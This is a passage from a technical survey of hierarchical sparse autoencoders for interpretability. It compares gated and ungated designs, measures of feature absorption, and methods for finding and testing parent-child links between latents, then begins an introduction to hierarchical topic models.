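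Every 5,000 training steps, each latent is matched to a parent, the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. Choosing parents by atom similarity, or by how often latents fire together, worked about equally well.

Between these updates, a structural loss ties each parent to its children. For a parent $i$ with children $C_i$, the loss is

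$$\Big\| f_i(x) - \sum_{j \in C_i} f_j(x) \Big\|_2^2,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the vector that latent $i$ contributes, its strength times its atom. This term has a weight of 0.01 in the total. Training also swaps a random 5% of parents for the sum of their children when it reconstructs the input. (Read literally, the printed formula would swap 95% of them, which is presumably a slip.)

This loss favours child latents that include the parent's contribution, unlike those in an H-SAE. Suppose the dog latent contributes $d$ on a corgi token. If the corgi latent contributes only the remainder $c$, the structural loss is $\|d - c\|^2 = 2$. If it contributes $d + c$, the loss is $\|c\|^2 = 1$. The larger SAE therefore stores the full corgi vector, including the dog direction. In a single dictionary that would be a merged atom, but here the dog latent belongs to another SAE, which has to represent the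 dog direction anyway.

When the input is a dog of no stated breed, the dog latent contributes $d$ and its breed latents contribute nothing, so the structural loss is again 1. To reduce this loss, the larger SAE needs a child latent for dogs in general as well as children for the breeds. The general dog latent can then stop firing on corgis when the corgi latent in the same SAE fires instead, because nothing links the two.

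Luo and colleagues trained on 100 million activation vectors from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction was almost identical to that of separately trained SAEs, and absorption on the first-letter test was about half as high at the two larger sizes:

| Latents | Variance explained, HSAE | Variance explained, separate SAEs | Absorption, HSAE | Absorption, separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61.2% | 61.3% | 0.017 | 0.012 |
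| 4,096 | 65.1% | 65.1% | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 8,192 | 68.5% | 68.4% | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| 16,384 | 71.0% | 71.2% | 0.078 | 0.156 |

They hadn't set out to reduce absorption, and they suggest that hierarchical structure helps in general, as it does in Matryoshka SAEs.

Without a gate, a child can fire while its parent is inactive. The HSAE's activation coverage, the share of a child's firings on which its parent also fires, was 77% at layer 13, compared with 66% for SAEs trained separately and linked afterwards. At layers 6 and 20, the HSAE reached 75% and 80%. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B it reached only 35%, compared with 31% for the separately trained SAEs. Luo and colleagues say it's unclear whether children fire without their parents because of the method or because the activations aren't hierarchical.

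Another test measured how well the children predict their parent, using the rule that a parent should be on whenever at least one child is. At layer 13 the rule made 21.3 errors on average, compared with 36.1 for links added after training. Most of this improvement came from the structural loss, since removing it raised the count to 29.7, while the random swaps lowered the count by only 0.9.

When given examples of what activates each latent, the language model Qwen3-Max accepted more of the HSAE's links than of the links added afterwards. But under the prompt, a link qualified if either concept was a more specific version of the other, so an upside-down link, with dog under corgi, could have passed. The example trees also mix is-a relations with looser ones. A broad latent for writing and language has children for written material, text content and the action of reading, and written material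 splits into documents and paper.

### Gates through every ancestor

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues puts all its latents in one dictionary, divided into layers, and gives each latent at most one parent from an earlier layer. (These are layers of the dictionary, not of the language model.) If $p(i)$ is the parent of latent $i$, its final strength is

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f_{p(i)}^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

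The parent's own strength has already passed the same test, so a latent can fire only if all its ancestors do. Latents without a real parent are attached to an imaginary root, which doesn't restrict when they fire.

The loss sums the reconstruction errors from the first layer, from the first two layers, and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Each layer also has its own limit on active latents. In the sparsest four-layer version, these limits are 21, 5, 4 and 2, which Cao and colleagues copied from the average activity in a trained Matryoshka SAE. Most active latents are therefore at the top of the tree, and at most two of the last layer's 10,752 latents are active on any token.

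A gate makes dead latents, which never fire, more likely. A child under a rarely active parent gets few chances to fire and therefore few training updates. Every 3,000 steps at first, and later up to 10,000 steps apart, the algorithm moves dead children to parents under which they could be useful. A parent's capacity $C_p$ is the total training loss on the inputs where it fires. If the parent has $k_p$ children, its capacity per child is $C_p / k_p$. The algorithm looks for the allocation of children that maximizes the lowest capacity per child.

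Suppose a dog latent has a capacity of 12, a furniture latent has a capacity of 5, and there are four children to place. Giving each parent two children yields payoffs of 6 and 2.5. Giving dog three and furniture one yields 4 and 5, so the algorithm chooses the second option. It can find the best allocation by placing children one at a time, each under the parent where its payoff would be highest.

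This rule depends on error rather than meaning, so a dead child latent moved under the dog latent doesn't have to be related to dogs beforehand. It has to learn something useful on the inputs where the dog latent fires. That could be a breed, but it could equally be leashes or veterinary language.

In the GPT-2 small experiments where MP-SAEs did badly, Tree SAEs of the same size (about 24,000 latents) matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, did much better than plain TopK SAEs, and reconstructed the vectors better than either. They also produced more parent-child pairs that passed the paper's own test of hierarchy. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs beat Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and with about 49,000 the two performed about equally. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they were not copies of one another.

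### Finer concepts under a human label

In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) apply a gated dictionary to concept models, which are image classifiers that first predict human-named concepts and then use them to make a final decision. Labelling fine-grained concepts is expensive, so the researchers label only the broad ones and use a hierarchical SAE (HiSAE) to find the rest.

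HiSAE works on the vector that the classifier computes for one labelled concept. It selects the strongest top-level latents, then the strongest sub-latents under each, and adds up their contributions. The loss is plain reconstruction error, without the H-SAE's extra term for the parents alone, so it doesn't prevent a parent from contributing little itself and mainly controlling whether its children can be selected. The latents then supply labels for training a new classifier with a deeper concept tree.

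Hill and colleagues held back the labels for finer concepts and tested whether the new classifier could predict them. Only one dataset, a synthetic collection of kitchen scenes, had labels for two hidden levels, such as apple and red apple. The average ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 at the first hidden level and 0.79 at the second. On four other datasets, where they could check only the first level, it ranged from 0.84 on photographs of birds to 0.94 on pairs of handwritten digits. The classifiers were almost as accurate on their original tasks as versions with a shallower tree, within one percentage point.

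These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Hill and colleagues matched each hidden concept to its best-fitting latent and dropped matches scoring 0.7 or below, which leaves out the concepts that the HiSAE missed. On the kitchen scenes, it found a majority of the concepts at the second level in every run. Still, this is a more direct test of is-a structure than spelling, because a red apple is a kind of apple. The human label also fixes the meaning of the top of each tree, which is help that an SAE trained on a language model's raw activations doesn't have.

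### What the gate guarantees

If the corgi latent is a child of the dog latent, a gate guarantees that the dog latent fires whenever the corgi latent does, so hard absorption between the two is impossible and activation coverage is 100%. High coverage in a gated SAE is therefore not evidence that a link is correct, because the gate produces it for any linked pair.

The guarantee covers only pairs that the tree links. In an H-SAE, dog and corgi may both be top-level latents. No gate connects them, so the corgi latent can absorb the dog direction, as in any TopK SAE. In a Tree SAE, the corgi latent might be a direct child of the animal latent. Its atom could then be $d + c$, and the SAE would reconstruct a corgi as $a + (d + c)$ with the dog latent inactive. This satisfies every gate and uses two latents instead of three.

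The gate also barely constrains how strongly the parent fires. In a Tree SAE, the dog latent has to be among the strongest in its layer, but any value above zero is then enough. In an H-SAE, it has to be among the top 32. A dog latent at 0.3 can open the gate as well as one at 1, so soft absorption remains possible. When Grandien and colleagues trained an H-SAE on image vectors, parent and child strengths were poorly correlated even though the two always fired together.

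A parent latent's errors also affect its children. If the dog latent fails to fire on an unusual corgi, the gate switches off the corgi latent, even if its own encoder detected the breed. An ungated SAE would at least have kept the corgi latent.

Above all, the gate can't ensure that the linked latents mean dog and corgi. If the parent of the corgi latent fires on all nouns, the gate never blocks the corgi latent, because "corgi" is a noun, but the link is useless as taxonomy. A parent may also fire weakly for no clear reason. In one of Cao's Tree SAEs, a latent for times and days also fired faintly on words like "Republican", always alongside a latent for politics.

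Cao and colleagues argue that the layered loss prevents such mismatches, because the parent has to help rebuild the child's concept. Their proof considers a single parent, a single child and inputs that contain only the child concept. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosines of the parent and child atoms with the true direction of that concept. If the two atoms are perpendicular, the lowest loss is

$$2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2.$$

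When both atoms are at 45 degrees to the concept, this equals 0.5. When the parent points directly at the concept and the child contributes nothing, it equals zero. The proof therefore rules out an unrelated parent, but in its best solution the dog latent has become a corgi latent. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this as one of two possible outcomes.

In practice, tokens of other dogs keep the parent atom closer to $d$. In the earlier example, where a quarter of dog tokens are corgis, the single atom of a too-narrow dictionary pointed along $d + 0.30c$. With a gated corgi child and the two-layer loss, the best parent atom points along $d + 0.16c$. The child roughly halves the contamination but doesn't remove it, because the first layer still has to reconstruct corgis without the child.

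Measurements of the atoms don't show whether the parent-child links are meaningful. Among pairs with full coverage, the average absolute cosine between parent and child atoms was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. We'd expect low values if a child atom for corgis stored only what distinguishes them from other dogs. Unrelated latents would also have low values, because two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03.

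### The shape of the tree

The designs also limit which hierarchies they can represent:

| | H-SAE | HSAE | Tree SAE | HiSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a child fire alone? | No | Yes | No | No |
| How a child gets its parent | Fixed from the start | Most similar latent, updated during training | Assigned, then changed if the child is dead | Fixed from the start |
| Children per parent | 16 or 64 | Any number | Any number | A fixed number |
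| Levels tested | 2 | 4 | 2 and 4 | 2 |

An H-SAE gives every top-level latent the same number of children, however many kinds the concept has. A latent for a single punctuation mark gets as many children as a latent for animals. On images, Grandien and colleagues found that the resulting families lacked semantic meaning and that children were often more abstract than their parents.

Luo and colleagues tested how a more rigid tree affects their error count, which was 21.3 for the standard HSAE. Allowing at most two children per parent raised it to 22.8, requiring every latent to have a parent raised it to 24.0, and freezing the links early in training raised it to 24.2. These differences are small compared with the gain from the structural loss, but the error count was lower with the more flexible tree in every case.

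Depth is a more serious limit for the running example. An H-SAE has two levels, so it can link corgi to dog, or dog to animal, but not all three. If dog and animal are both top-level latents, the dog latent can still absorb animal. Both the H-SAE and HiSAE could in principle nest further dictionaries inside their children, but Hill and colleagues stopped at two levels to keep evaluation simple. An HSAE or Tree SAE has four levels, which is enough for corgi, dog and animal, but not for the six levels that WordNet places between dog and animal.

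Reports on dead latents differ. Muchane and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of latents stayed silent over a million tokens. Cao and colleagues list the high number of dead latents as a limitation of the Tree SAE, but they also show a run in which reassignment brought the rate almost to zero, compared with 8% in one layer without it. The training settings probably explain the difference. That run used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents in every layer, whereas the main models used it only in the first layer because this improved reconstruction, though it left more latents dead. Halfway through training, the algorithm also moves any remaining dead latents to the root, which lets them fire freely but takes them out of the hierarchy. Cao and colleagues think a softer gate would work better than further tuning of the reassignment.

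All four designs allow a latent only one parent. This matters little for is-a links between nouns, since nouns in WordNet rarely have more than one parent. It may matter more for the latents that SAEs learn. For example, a latent that fires on full stops in French text belongs equally under punctuation and French, though only its link to punctuation is an is-a link.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, drop this restriction. Their Adaptive Graph SAE gives each latent no parent, one parent or several, and alternates between choosing parents and retraining the dictionary. A set of parents has to pass three tests:

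- All the parents fire on a large enough share of the child's firings.
- The parents' combined contribution resembles the child's more closely than that of any rival set, including the empty set.
- The child reduces the reconstruction error beyond what its parents achieve.

Shen and colleagues report that the method recovered every parent set in an artificial dataset with a known graph.

Shen and colleagues also use the links to repair absorption. In the soft absorption example, the dog latent fires at 0.3 and the corgi atom is $0.7d + c$. The repair moves the $0.7d$ from the corgi atom to the dog latent, which then fires at $0.3 + 0.7 = 1$. The reconstruction doesn't change. They report that the repair substantially reduces absorption.

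But the method has to find the link before it can repair it. If the dog latent never fires on corgis, the pair fails the first test, so the method does not repair the worst cases of hard absorption. The second test causes a problem when the repair is complete. It scores a set of parents as one minus the squared distance between the parents' and the child's contributions, divided by the child's squared length. Before the repair, dog scores 0.22 as the parent of corgi, which is higher than the empty set's score of 0. After a complete repair, the corgi atom is just $c$, which has no component along $d$, and the score falls to −1. The method would then remove a correct link because the dictionary had separated the two concepts.

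## How are parent-child links found and tested in a trained dictionary?

Most SAEs produce an unordered list of latents, so researchers have to look for the hierarchy after training. They run the trained SAE on a large dataset and record which latents fire on which inputs. If a corgi latent almost never fires without a dog latent, for example, they make dog the parent of corgi. This rule is easy to apply to thousands of latents, but it also links some unrelated ones, and even a correct link can hide soft absorption.

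### From firing counts to a graph

For a parent $p$ and a child $c$, the usual score is activation coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{N(p \text{ and } c)}{N(c)},$$

where $N$ counts inputs. Suppose an SAE has read 100,000 tokens. Its dog latent fired on 1,000 of them, its corgi latent on 100, and both on 95. Coverage is 0.95 with dog as the parent but only 0.095 with corgi as the parent, so the link runs from dog to corgi.

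The table gives invented counts for a few more latents. Latent X has no clear meaning and fires on 20,000 tokens, a fifth of the total.

| Child | Firings | Dog also fires | Animal also fires | Latent X also fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi | 100 | 95 (0.95) | 93 (0.93) | 98 (0.98) |
| Poodle | 80 | 12 (0.15) | 76 (0.95) | 78 (0.98) |
| Leash | 50 | 46 (0.92) | 46 (0.92) | 49 (0.98) |
| Heron | 60 | 0 (0.00) | 57 (0.95) | 59 (0.98) |
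| Dog | 1,000 | – | 960 (0.96) | 970 (0.97) |
| Animal | 5,000 | 960 (0.19) | – | 4,800 (0.96) |

Grandien and colleagues turn such scores into a graph in four steps:

1. Discard latents that fire too rarely for reliable counts (on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images).
2. Draw a link wherever coverage is at least 0.9.
3. Remove groups whose top latent has fewer than five descendants, which are usually noise. Also remove any latent whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary.
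4. Apply transitive reduction, which deletes links that a longer path already implies.

In the table, 13 pairs reach 0.9. If latent X also covers hundreds of latents outside the table, step 3 removes it and its six links. Step 4 then deletes the links from animal to corgi and from animal to leash, because animal already connects to both through dog. Five links remain: animal to dog, poodle and heron, and dog to corgi and leash. The pruning has to come before the reduction because latent X would otherwise keep only its link to animal in this group, and its number of children would no longer identify it.

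The finished graph still has two faults. The poodle latent is directly under animal instead of dog because of hard absorption, which stops the dog latent from firing on most mentions of poodles. The leash latent is under dog because leashes nearly always appear with dogs in this text.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) confirms the first problem on the spelling task. Across 31 SAEs, it found 7,067 absorbing latents, none of which lay inside the latent it absorbed from. This is nearly true by definition, since a latent counts as absorbing only if it fires where the other one doesn't, but it still matters for building trees. In one SAE, a latent for "st" fired in place of the latent for S on some words. Every word that starts with "st" also starts with S, yet a rule that required strict containment would reject the link.

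### Other ways to score a pair

The graph method that Grandien and colleagues adapted comes from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, a system that breaks the representations of the image model CLIP into named concepts. It weights each of the child's firings by the child's strength, $a_c$:

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ fires}} a_c(x)}.$$

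Suppose the corgi latent fires at strength 1 on nine inputs where the dog latent also fires, and at 0.1 on one input where it doesn't. Unweighted coverage is 0.90, but weighted coverage is 0.99 because the corgi latent fired only weakly on the input the dog latent missed. Wittenmayer and colleagues inspected the resulting graphs and set their threshold at 0.75, the lowest value that avoided spurious children.

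Masked cosine similarity compares how strongly two latents fire as well as when they fire. It treats their strengths as vectors, with one entry per input, and measures the cosine between them only on inputs where one chosen latent fires. The original version calculates this once with each latent as the chosen one and keeps the larger value, so it can't tell parent from child. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann and colleagues used only the inputs on which the child fires and multiplied the result by the ratio of the child's maximum strength to the parent's. They required a score above 0.6 to link latents across SAEs of increasing width. When a latent had several possible parents, they kept only the best match so that the display would be a tree. They caution against reading these trees as a full picture of the model's structure.

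In an example with three corgis, the corgi latent fires at 1, 0.8 and 0.5. With soft absorption as in the running example, the dog latent fires at 0.3, 0.44 and 0.65 on the same corgis. Coverage is a perfect 1. The mismatch between the two latents lowers the masked cosine to 0.85, which is still above 0.6.

Cao and colleagues compared four variants of masked cosine similarity, with and without the scaling and with strengths or simple on/off values. The unscaled on/off version found the most pairs that passed their own test of hierarchy (described below), and the scaled version with strengths found the fewest. The on/off version is just coverage in another form. If the child fires on $N(c)$ inputs and the parent joins it on $N(p \text{ and } c)$ of them, the cosine is

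$$\frac{N(p \text{ and } c)}{\sqrt{N(p \text{ and } c)}\,\sqrt{N(c)}} = \sqrt{\text{coverage}},$$

so it ranks all pairs in the same order.

An earlier method relied much more on frequency. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on vectors for the abstracts of astronomy and machine-learning papers, and grouped the latents into "feature families". For each pair of latents, it divided the number of joint firings by one latent's total firings. It kept values above 0.1 and found the loop-free set of links with the highest total score (a maximum spanning tree). It pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. The 0.1 threshold is very loose, since a child could fire without its parent almost 90% of the time.

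The evidence for these families was that parents and children fired together more often than siblings did, typically 7 to 12 times as often in astronomy and 1.2 to 3.5 times in machine learning. Some of this difference follows from the method, which always makes the more frequent latent the parent. If all the latents fired independently, the ratio would still be above 1, because it would equal the parent's frequency divided by a typical child's.

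### False parents

Cao and colleagues found real counterparts to latent X. One latent in a Tree SAE fired on 20% of test tokens but had no meaning they could find. Its atom points along the direction in which GPT-2's activations vary most, so they call it a "PCA feature", after the standard method for finding that direction. Most of the rarer, interpretable latents had perfect coverage with it, so a test based on coverage alone would make it their parent.

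Cao and colleagues attribute this to how often the latent fires, but frequency can't fully explain it. A latent that fired on a random 20% of tokens would have a coverage of about 0.20 with every child, so this one must fire on the same tokens as the others for some further reason. One possibility is the Tree SAE's gate, if those latents are below this latent in the tree.

One correction is to divide coverage by the parent's overall firing rate. For the table above, dog then scores 95 as the parent of corgi, animal scores 19 and latent X scores 5. This correctly puts latent X last, but it also penalises any parent for being general. A proper latent for "physical object" would also fire very often, so it would score about as badly as latent X.

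The other false parent was the time latent, which also fires weakly on words like "Republican". Measured by coverage, it had three children. Two were special cases of time, such as a latent for "Monday", but the third was the politics latent, because coverage counts any activation above zero.

Neither of the more elaborate scores solves this problem. Weighted coverage accounts for the child's strength but not the parent's. A cosine ignores overall scale, so if the politics latent always fires at 1 and the time latent always fires alongside it at 0.05, the masked cosine is 1. Scaling by maximum strengths doesn't help either, because the time latent reaches its maximum on other tokens, where it does detect times. Requiring a minimum strength for the parent would remove this link, but it would also remove true links under soft absorption, where the dog latent may fire only weakly on the clearest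 examples of corgis.

### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, that the parent's atom should help to rebuild the child's concept. Let $d_c^*$ be the true direction of the child's concept, and let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the two atoms. All three have length 1, and the score is

$$S = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\ d_c^* \cdot d_p\right).$$

In the running example, a corgi's direction is an equal mix of dog and a corgi-specific remainder. With separate atoms for the two, both dot products and the score are 0.71. The time latent scores poorly as the parent of the politics latent because the time atom barely points towards politics.

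Nobody knows the true direction, so Cao and colleagues estimate it by training a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all others. They can't use the child's encoder instead, because training pushes it to be nearly perpendicular to the parent's atom. They then rank every atom in the dictionary by how closely it matches the probe. In their main test, a pair passes if the parent and child atoms are both in the top five.

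In the test, the PCA feature ranked only within the top 20,000 of about 24,600 atoms for the ten latents it covered best, far outside the top five. In a Matryoshka SAE, one of two children with coverage above 0.98 was unrelated to its parent, and its probe matched the parent's atom poorly. In ordinary TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage passed the test more often, so coverage is informative about which latents belong together.

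The reconstruction condition can't replace coverage, though. For the "Monday" latent, the time latent's atom ranked third, behind the atom of an unrelated latent that fires on number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly". The unrelated atom probably ranked second because "Monday" starts with "Mon". Coverage rules out this latent as a parent because it doesn't fire on most "Monday" tokens.

Meeting both conditions doesn't establish an is-a link. The probe is trained on the child latent's own firings, so it finds the direction of whatever that latent detects. If the network adds some of the dog direction to its vectors for leashes, dog can pass as the parent of leash. Soft absorption also passes. If the corgi atom has fully merged with the dog direction, its dot product rises to 1 while the parent's stays at 0.71, so the minimum doesn't change.

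Distant ancestors are also harder to detect than close ones. If a corgi's direction is an equal mix of animal, dog and corgi parts, the animal atom's cosine with it is 0.58. With nine equal parts, one for each WordNet level from animal down to corgi, the cosine would be 0.33. Other atoms could then easily push animal out of the top five, even though a corgi is an animal.

### Asking people and a language model

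Wittenmayer and colleagues had human raters check 990 links and 110 random pairs. The raters saw the images that most activated each latent, with the relevant regions highlighted, and scored how well the two concepts were related on a five-point scale. They rated most of the links "mostly" or "fully" related. The researchers excluded anyone who scored a random pair above 3. This removes careless raters, but it also guarantees low scores for the random pairs, so the difference in scores between links and random pairs is weaker evidence than it looks.

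Raters who see that two concepts are related haven't said which one is the parent. For that, Wittenmayer and colleagues gave 1,000 links to the language model GPT-5.5:

| Result | Links |
|---|---|
| Sampled | 1,000 |
| Both concepts coherent | 727 |
| A clear parent and child | 376 |
| Same direction as in the graph | 300 |

The reported accuracy is 80% (300 of 376), where random guessing would get half right. But the judge confirmed only 30% of all 1,000 links, and it found no clear parent-child relation in almost half of the pairs where both concepts were coherent. The prompt also allowed parts as children, with "tail" under "dog" as an example, so the share of true is-a links is presumably even lower.

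Naming latents gives some indirect support for the links. Wittenmayer and colleagues name a latent by finding the word whose CLIP vector is closest to its atom. For a latent that fires on baked potatoes, the atom alone gave "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. Adding the atoms of its parents in the graph, including one for potatoes, produced the right name. We'd expect this if the child's atom stores only what distinguishes baked potatoes from other potatoes and the graph links it to the correct parent, but this is one selected example.

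### Requirements for a good hierarchy

Coverage, shared directions and human ratings each test one property of a link. Grandien and colleagues propose a fuller set of seven requirements at three levels, each with a score that can be computed without ground truth.

At the first level, each latent should be interpretable. As a proxy for interpretability, Grandien and colleagues use a monosemanticity score, which is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of images that activate the latent. Images that activate it more strongly get more weight.

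At the second level, the graph's structure should match the meaning of the concepts. A parent should be more abstract than its child, so a link scores 1 if the parent's monosemanticity is lower than the child's and 0 otherwise. Siblings should also resemble each other. To test this, Grandien and colleagues average the vectors of the 20 images that activate each child most strongly and compare the averages.

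The third level is about which latents fire on individual inputs. The table shows this level's four scores applied to the three corgis from before, plus a dog whose breed isn't stated, on which only the dog latent fires. Here $a_p$ and $a_c$ are how strongly the parent and child latents fire.

| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation implication | $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$ | 3/3 |
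| Activation dominance | $P(a_p \geq a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$ | 1/3 |
| Refinement frequency | $P(\text{some child fires} \mid a_p > 0)$ | 3/4 |
| Conditional correlation | $\rho(a_p,\ \max_c a_c)$ where some child fires | −1 |

Activation implication is plain coverage, and a low value suggests hard absorption. Dominance measures whether the parent is at least as strong as the child when both fire. Refinement frequency should be high but needn't reach 1, since some dogs have no stated breed. In the last row, $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the parent's strength always rises as its strongest child's rises and −1 if it always falls. The example has perfect implication but the worst possible correlation, so the two scores measure quite different things.

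Grandien and colleagues expect dominance and correlation to hold on average, but not on every input. For example, an image model can reasonably assign higher confidence to a picture showing an egg than to the egg having come from a chicken.

### Six SAE types on images

They trained six types of SAE on image data from three models. For CLIP and DINOv2, the input was one vector per image. For Gemma-4 E2B, a Google model that processes text and images, it was one vector per image patch, taken from layer 26 of 35 with no text prompt. Every SAE had about 6,144 latents, with 64 active at a time. For CLIP and DINOv2, they built the graph from 500,000 images and scored it on another 500,000.

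The H-SAE has built-in links. For the other five, Grandien and colleagues built graphs using the four steps above and weighted coverage. These are the results on CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Level 1 is the top of the hierarchy.

| SAE | Latents in graph | Links | Parents | Deepest level | Latents at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
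| EWG-SAE (weaker penalties for some groups) | 974 | 2,641 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested by dictionary size | 1,012 | 1,683 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested by active latents | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE (matching pursuit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |

The other two models gave a similar picture:

| SAE | DINOv2, latents | DINOv2, deepest level | Gemma-4, latents | Gemma-4, deepest level |
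|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 833 | 4.7 | 854 | 3.0 |
| EWG-SAE | 465 | 2.7 | 1,096 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested by dictionary size | 428 | 2.0 | 639 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested by active latents | 1,976 | 6.3 | 2,905 | 4.7 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | – | 245 | 1.3 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 6,137 | 2.0 |

Most of these graphs have few latents below the second level. A chain from animal to dog to corgi needs three levels, and only the Matryoshka SAE nested by the number of active latents has many latents that deep. This design favored a merged corgi atom in the earlier two-latent example, but the real SAE's smallest training stage allowed 64 active latents, so the pressure to merge was much weaker.

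The graph may also be shallower than it looks. On CLIP, about 1,700 latents, roughly half of those in the graph, had a sibling that overlapped heavily with them, meaning that both fired on more than half of the images where at least one did. Siblings like corgi and poodle should rarely fire together. Near-copies of one latent can also be mistaken for parent and child. If one copy fires on 1,000 images, the other on 880 and both on 870, the first covers 0.99 of the second's images and the second covers 0.87 of the first's, so the rarer copy becomes a child of the more common one. Grandien and colleagues found a clear increase in specificity from level 1 to level 2, but little change further down.

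The MP-SAE's graph was empty on CLIP because no group of latents fired together consistently enough to survive the procedure. On Gemma-4, two of the three runs produced a graph, each with a single parent. Grandien and colleagues think that choosing atoms one at a time keeps similar latents from firing together. But if dog and corgi had separate atoms, both would fire on a corgi, so the result also fits the heavy absorption that MP-SAEs showed in language models. Using masked cosine similarity instead of coverage produced a graph on CLIP, but its parents fired in only 12% of the cases where their children fired.

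The H-SAE has perfect implication because of its gate, but its monosemanticity was close to that of random images. Its abstractness score was near zero, compared with 0.5 for a random hierarchy, which means that in nearly every link the child activated on a more varied set of images than its parent. For instance, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that activated one child most strongly had nothing visible in common.

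The comparison is somewhat unfair to the H-SAE, because it was scored on all its links, while the other SAEs were scored only on the links left after thresholding and pruning. This might explain a score near 0.5, but not one near zero. The H-SAE also had only 361 top-level latents, with 32 active on every image, so the average parent fired on about 9% of images. With more top-level latents, its families might have made more sense, as they did in the language-model experiments.

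The plain TopK SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its latents entered the graph, and it scored high on abstractness and sibling similarity. Nesting by dictionary size greatly reduced absorption on the spelling task, but here it gave roughly random abstractness. Its latents were mostly general, and the links between them didn't lead from broader to narrower concepts.

### Does low coherence mean generality?

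The abstractness score is based on the assumption that a latent is more general if the images it fires on are less alike. Grandien and colleagues checked this on ImageNet's category tree by treating an image's membership of a category as a firing. The score was right for 94% of the links.

A broad ImageNet category contains all the images of its subcategories, so its images are almost certainly more varied. A noisy latent can also have varied images. Latent X would look like a highly abstract concept, and it would also get the maximum score for implication because it fires with everything. In this evaluation, only pruning latents with too many children protects against that kind of parent. The similarities also come from the vectors of the model under study. CLIP places billiard tables near swimming pools, so a "pool" latent that fires on both will score as more coherent than a person would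 judge it to be.

Wittenmayer and colleagues apply the graph method to image patches because whole images would link concepts, such as field and cow, merely for appearing in the same photograph. Grandien and colleagues used whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. They raised the threshold to 0.9 but still found coincidental groups, such as one that placed images of the moon and of plants under a latent for birds in flight. The comparison between SAE types gave similar results on Gemma-4's patches, with other thresholds and with masked cosine similarity, so it is probably sound for images even if individual links aren't.

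### How strong is the evidence for soft absorption?

Among the TopK SAE's links that passed the 0.9 threshold, parents were often weaker than their children, and their strengths were only weakly correlated. The Matryoshka SAEs did better but still had this problem. Every SAE with a graph had a positive average correlation, but also many families in which the parent weakened as its strongest child grew stronger. Grandien and colleagues interpret this as widespread soft absorption, and suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent strengths could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

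Not all of these low scores indicate absorption. If a network represents every dog with the same strength, however typical its breed, a faithful dog latent would be constant across dogs apart from noise, and its correlation with the corgi latent would be about zero. Dominance can also fail without absorption. If a corgi's vector is $d + 1.5c$, a faithful dictionary gives the child a strength of 1.5 and the parent 1.

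Negative correlations are stronger evidence, but they have another possible explanation. A close-up of an egg may activate the egg latent strongly but contain little evidence of a chicken, in which case the chicken latent should fire weakly. Telling these explanations apart would require a probe for the parent concept, which Grandien and colleagues didn't train. If the probe found the parent at full strength in the model's vector while the parent latent was faint, that would show that the dictionary had moved part of the concept elsewhere.

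Karvonen and colleagues had probes for first letters in language models, so the partial absorption they found is direct evidence of soft absorption, though only for spelling. The image results suggest that the same thing happens with kinds of objects, but nobody has yet used a probe for "dog" to measure how much of the dog direction the breed latents have absorbed.

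## How do hierarchical latent variable models learn a tree?

Hierarchical latent variable models assume that a hidden tree produced the data, and they search for the tree most likely to have done so. A latent variable model describes how hidden causes produce the data we see. ("Latent" here means hidden and is unrelated to the latents of an SAE.) For a collection of documents, the data are the words, and the hidden causes might be the subjects each document is about. Learning works backward from the words to infer the subjects.

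The simplest version for text is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which has topics but no tree. As Li and McCallum (2006) summarise it in *Pachinko Allocation*, LDA first draws a mixture of topics for each document from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions that add up to 1. An article about a dog show might get 70% dogs and 30% competitions. To generate each word, LDA picks a topic according to those proportions, then picks the word from that topic. The topics form an unordered set, so none is marked as more general than another.

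### A path for each document

Hierarchical LDA (hLDA) puts one topic at every node of a tree. Each document follows a single path down from the root, and all its words come from the topics on that path. *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process* (Griffiths, Jordan and colleagues, 2003) introduced hLDA, and *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) extended it to trees of unlimited depth.

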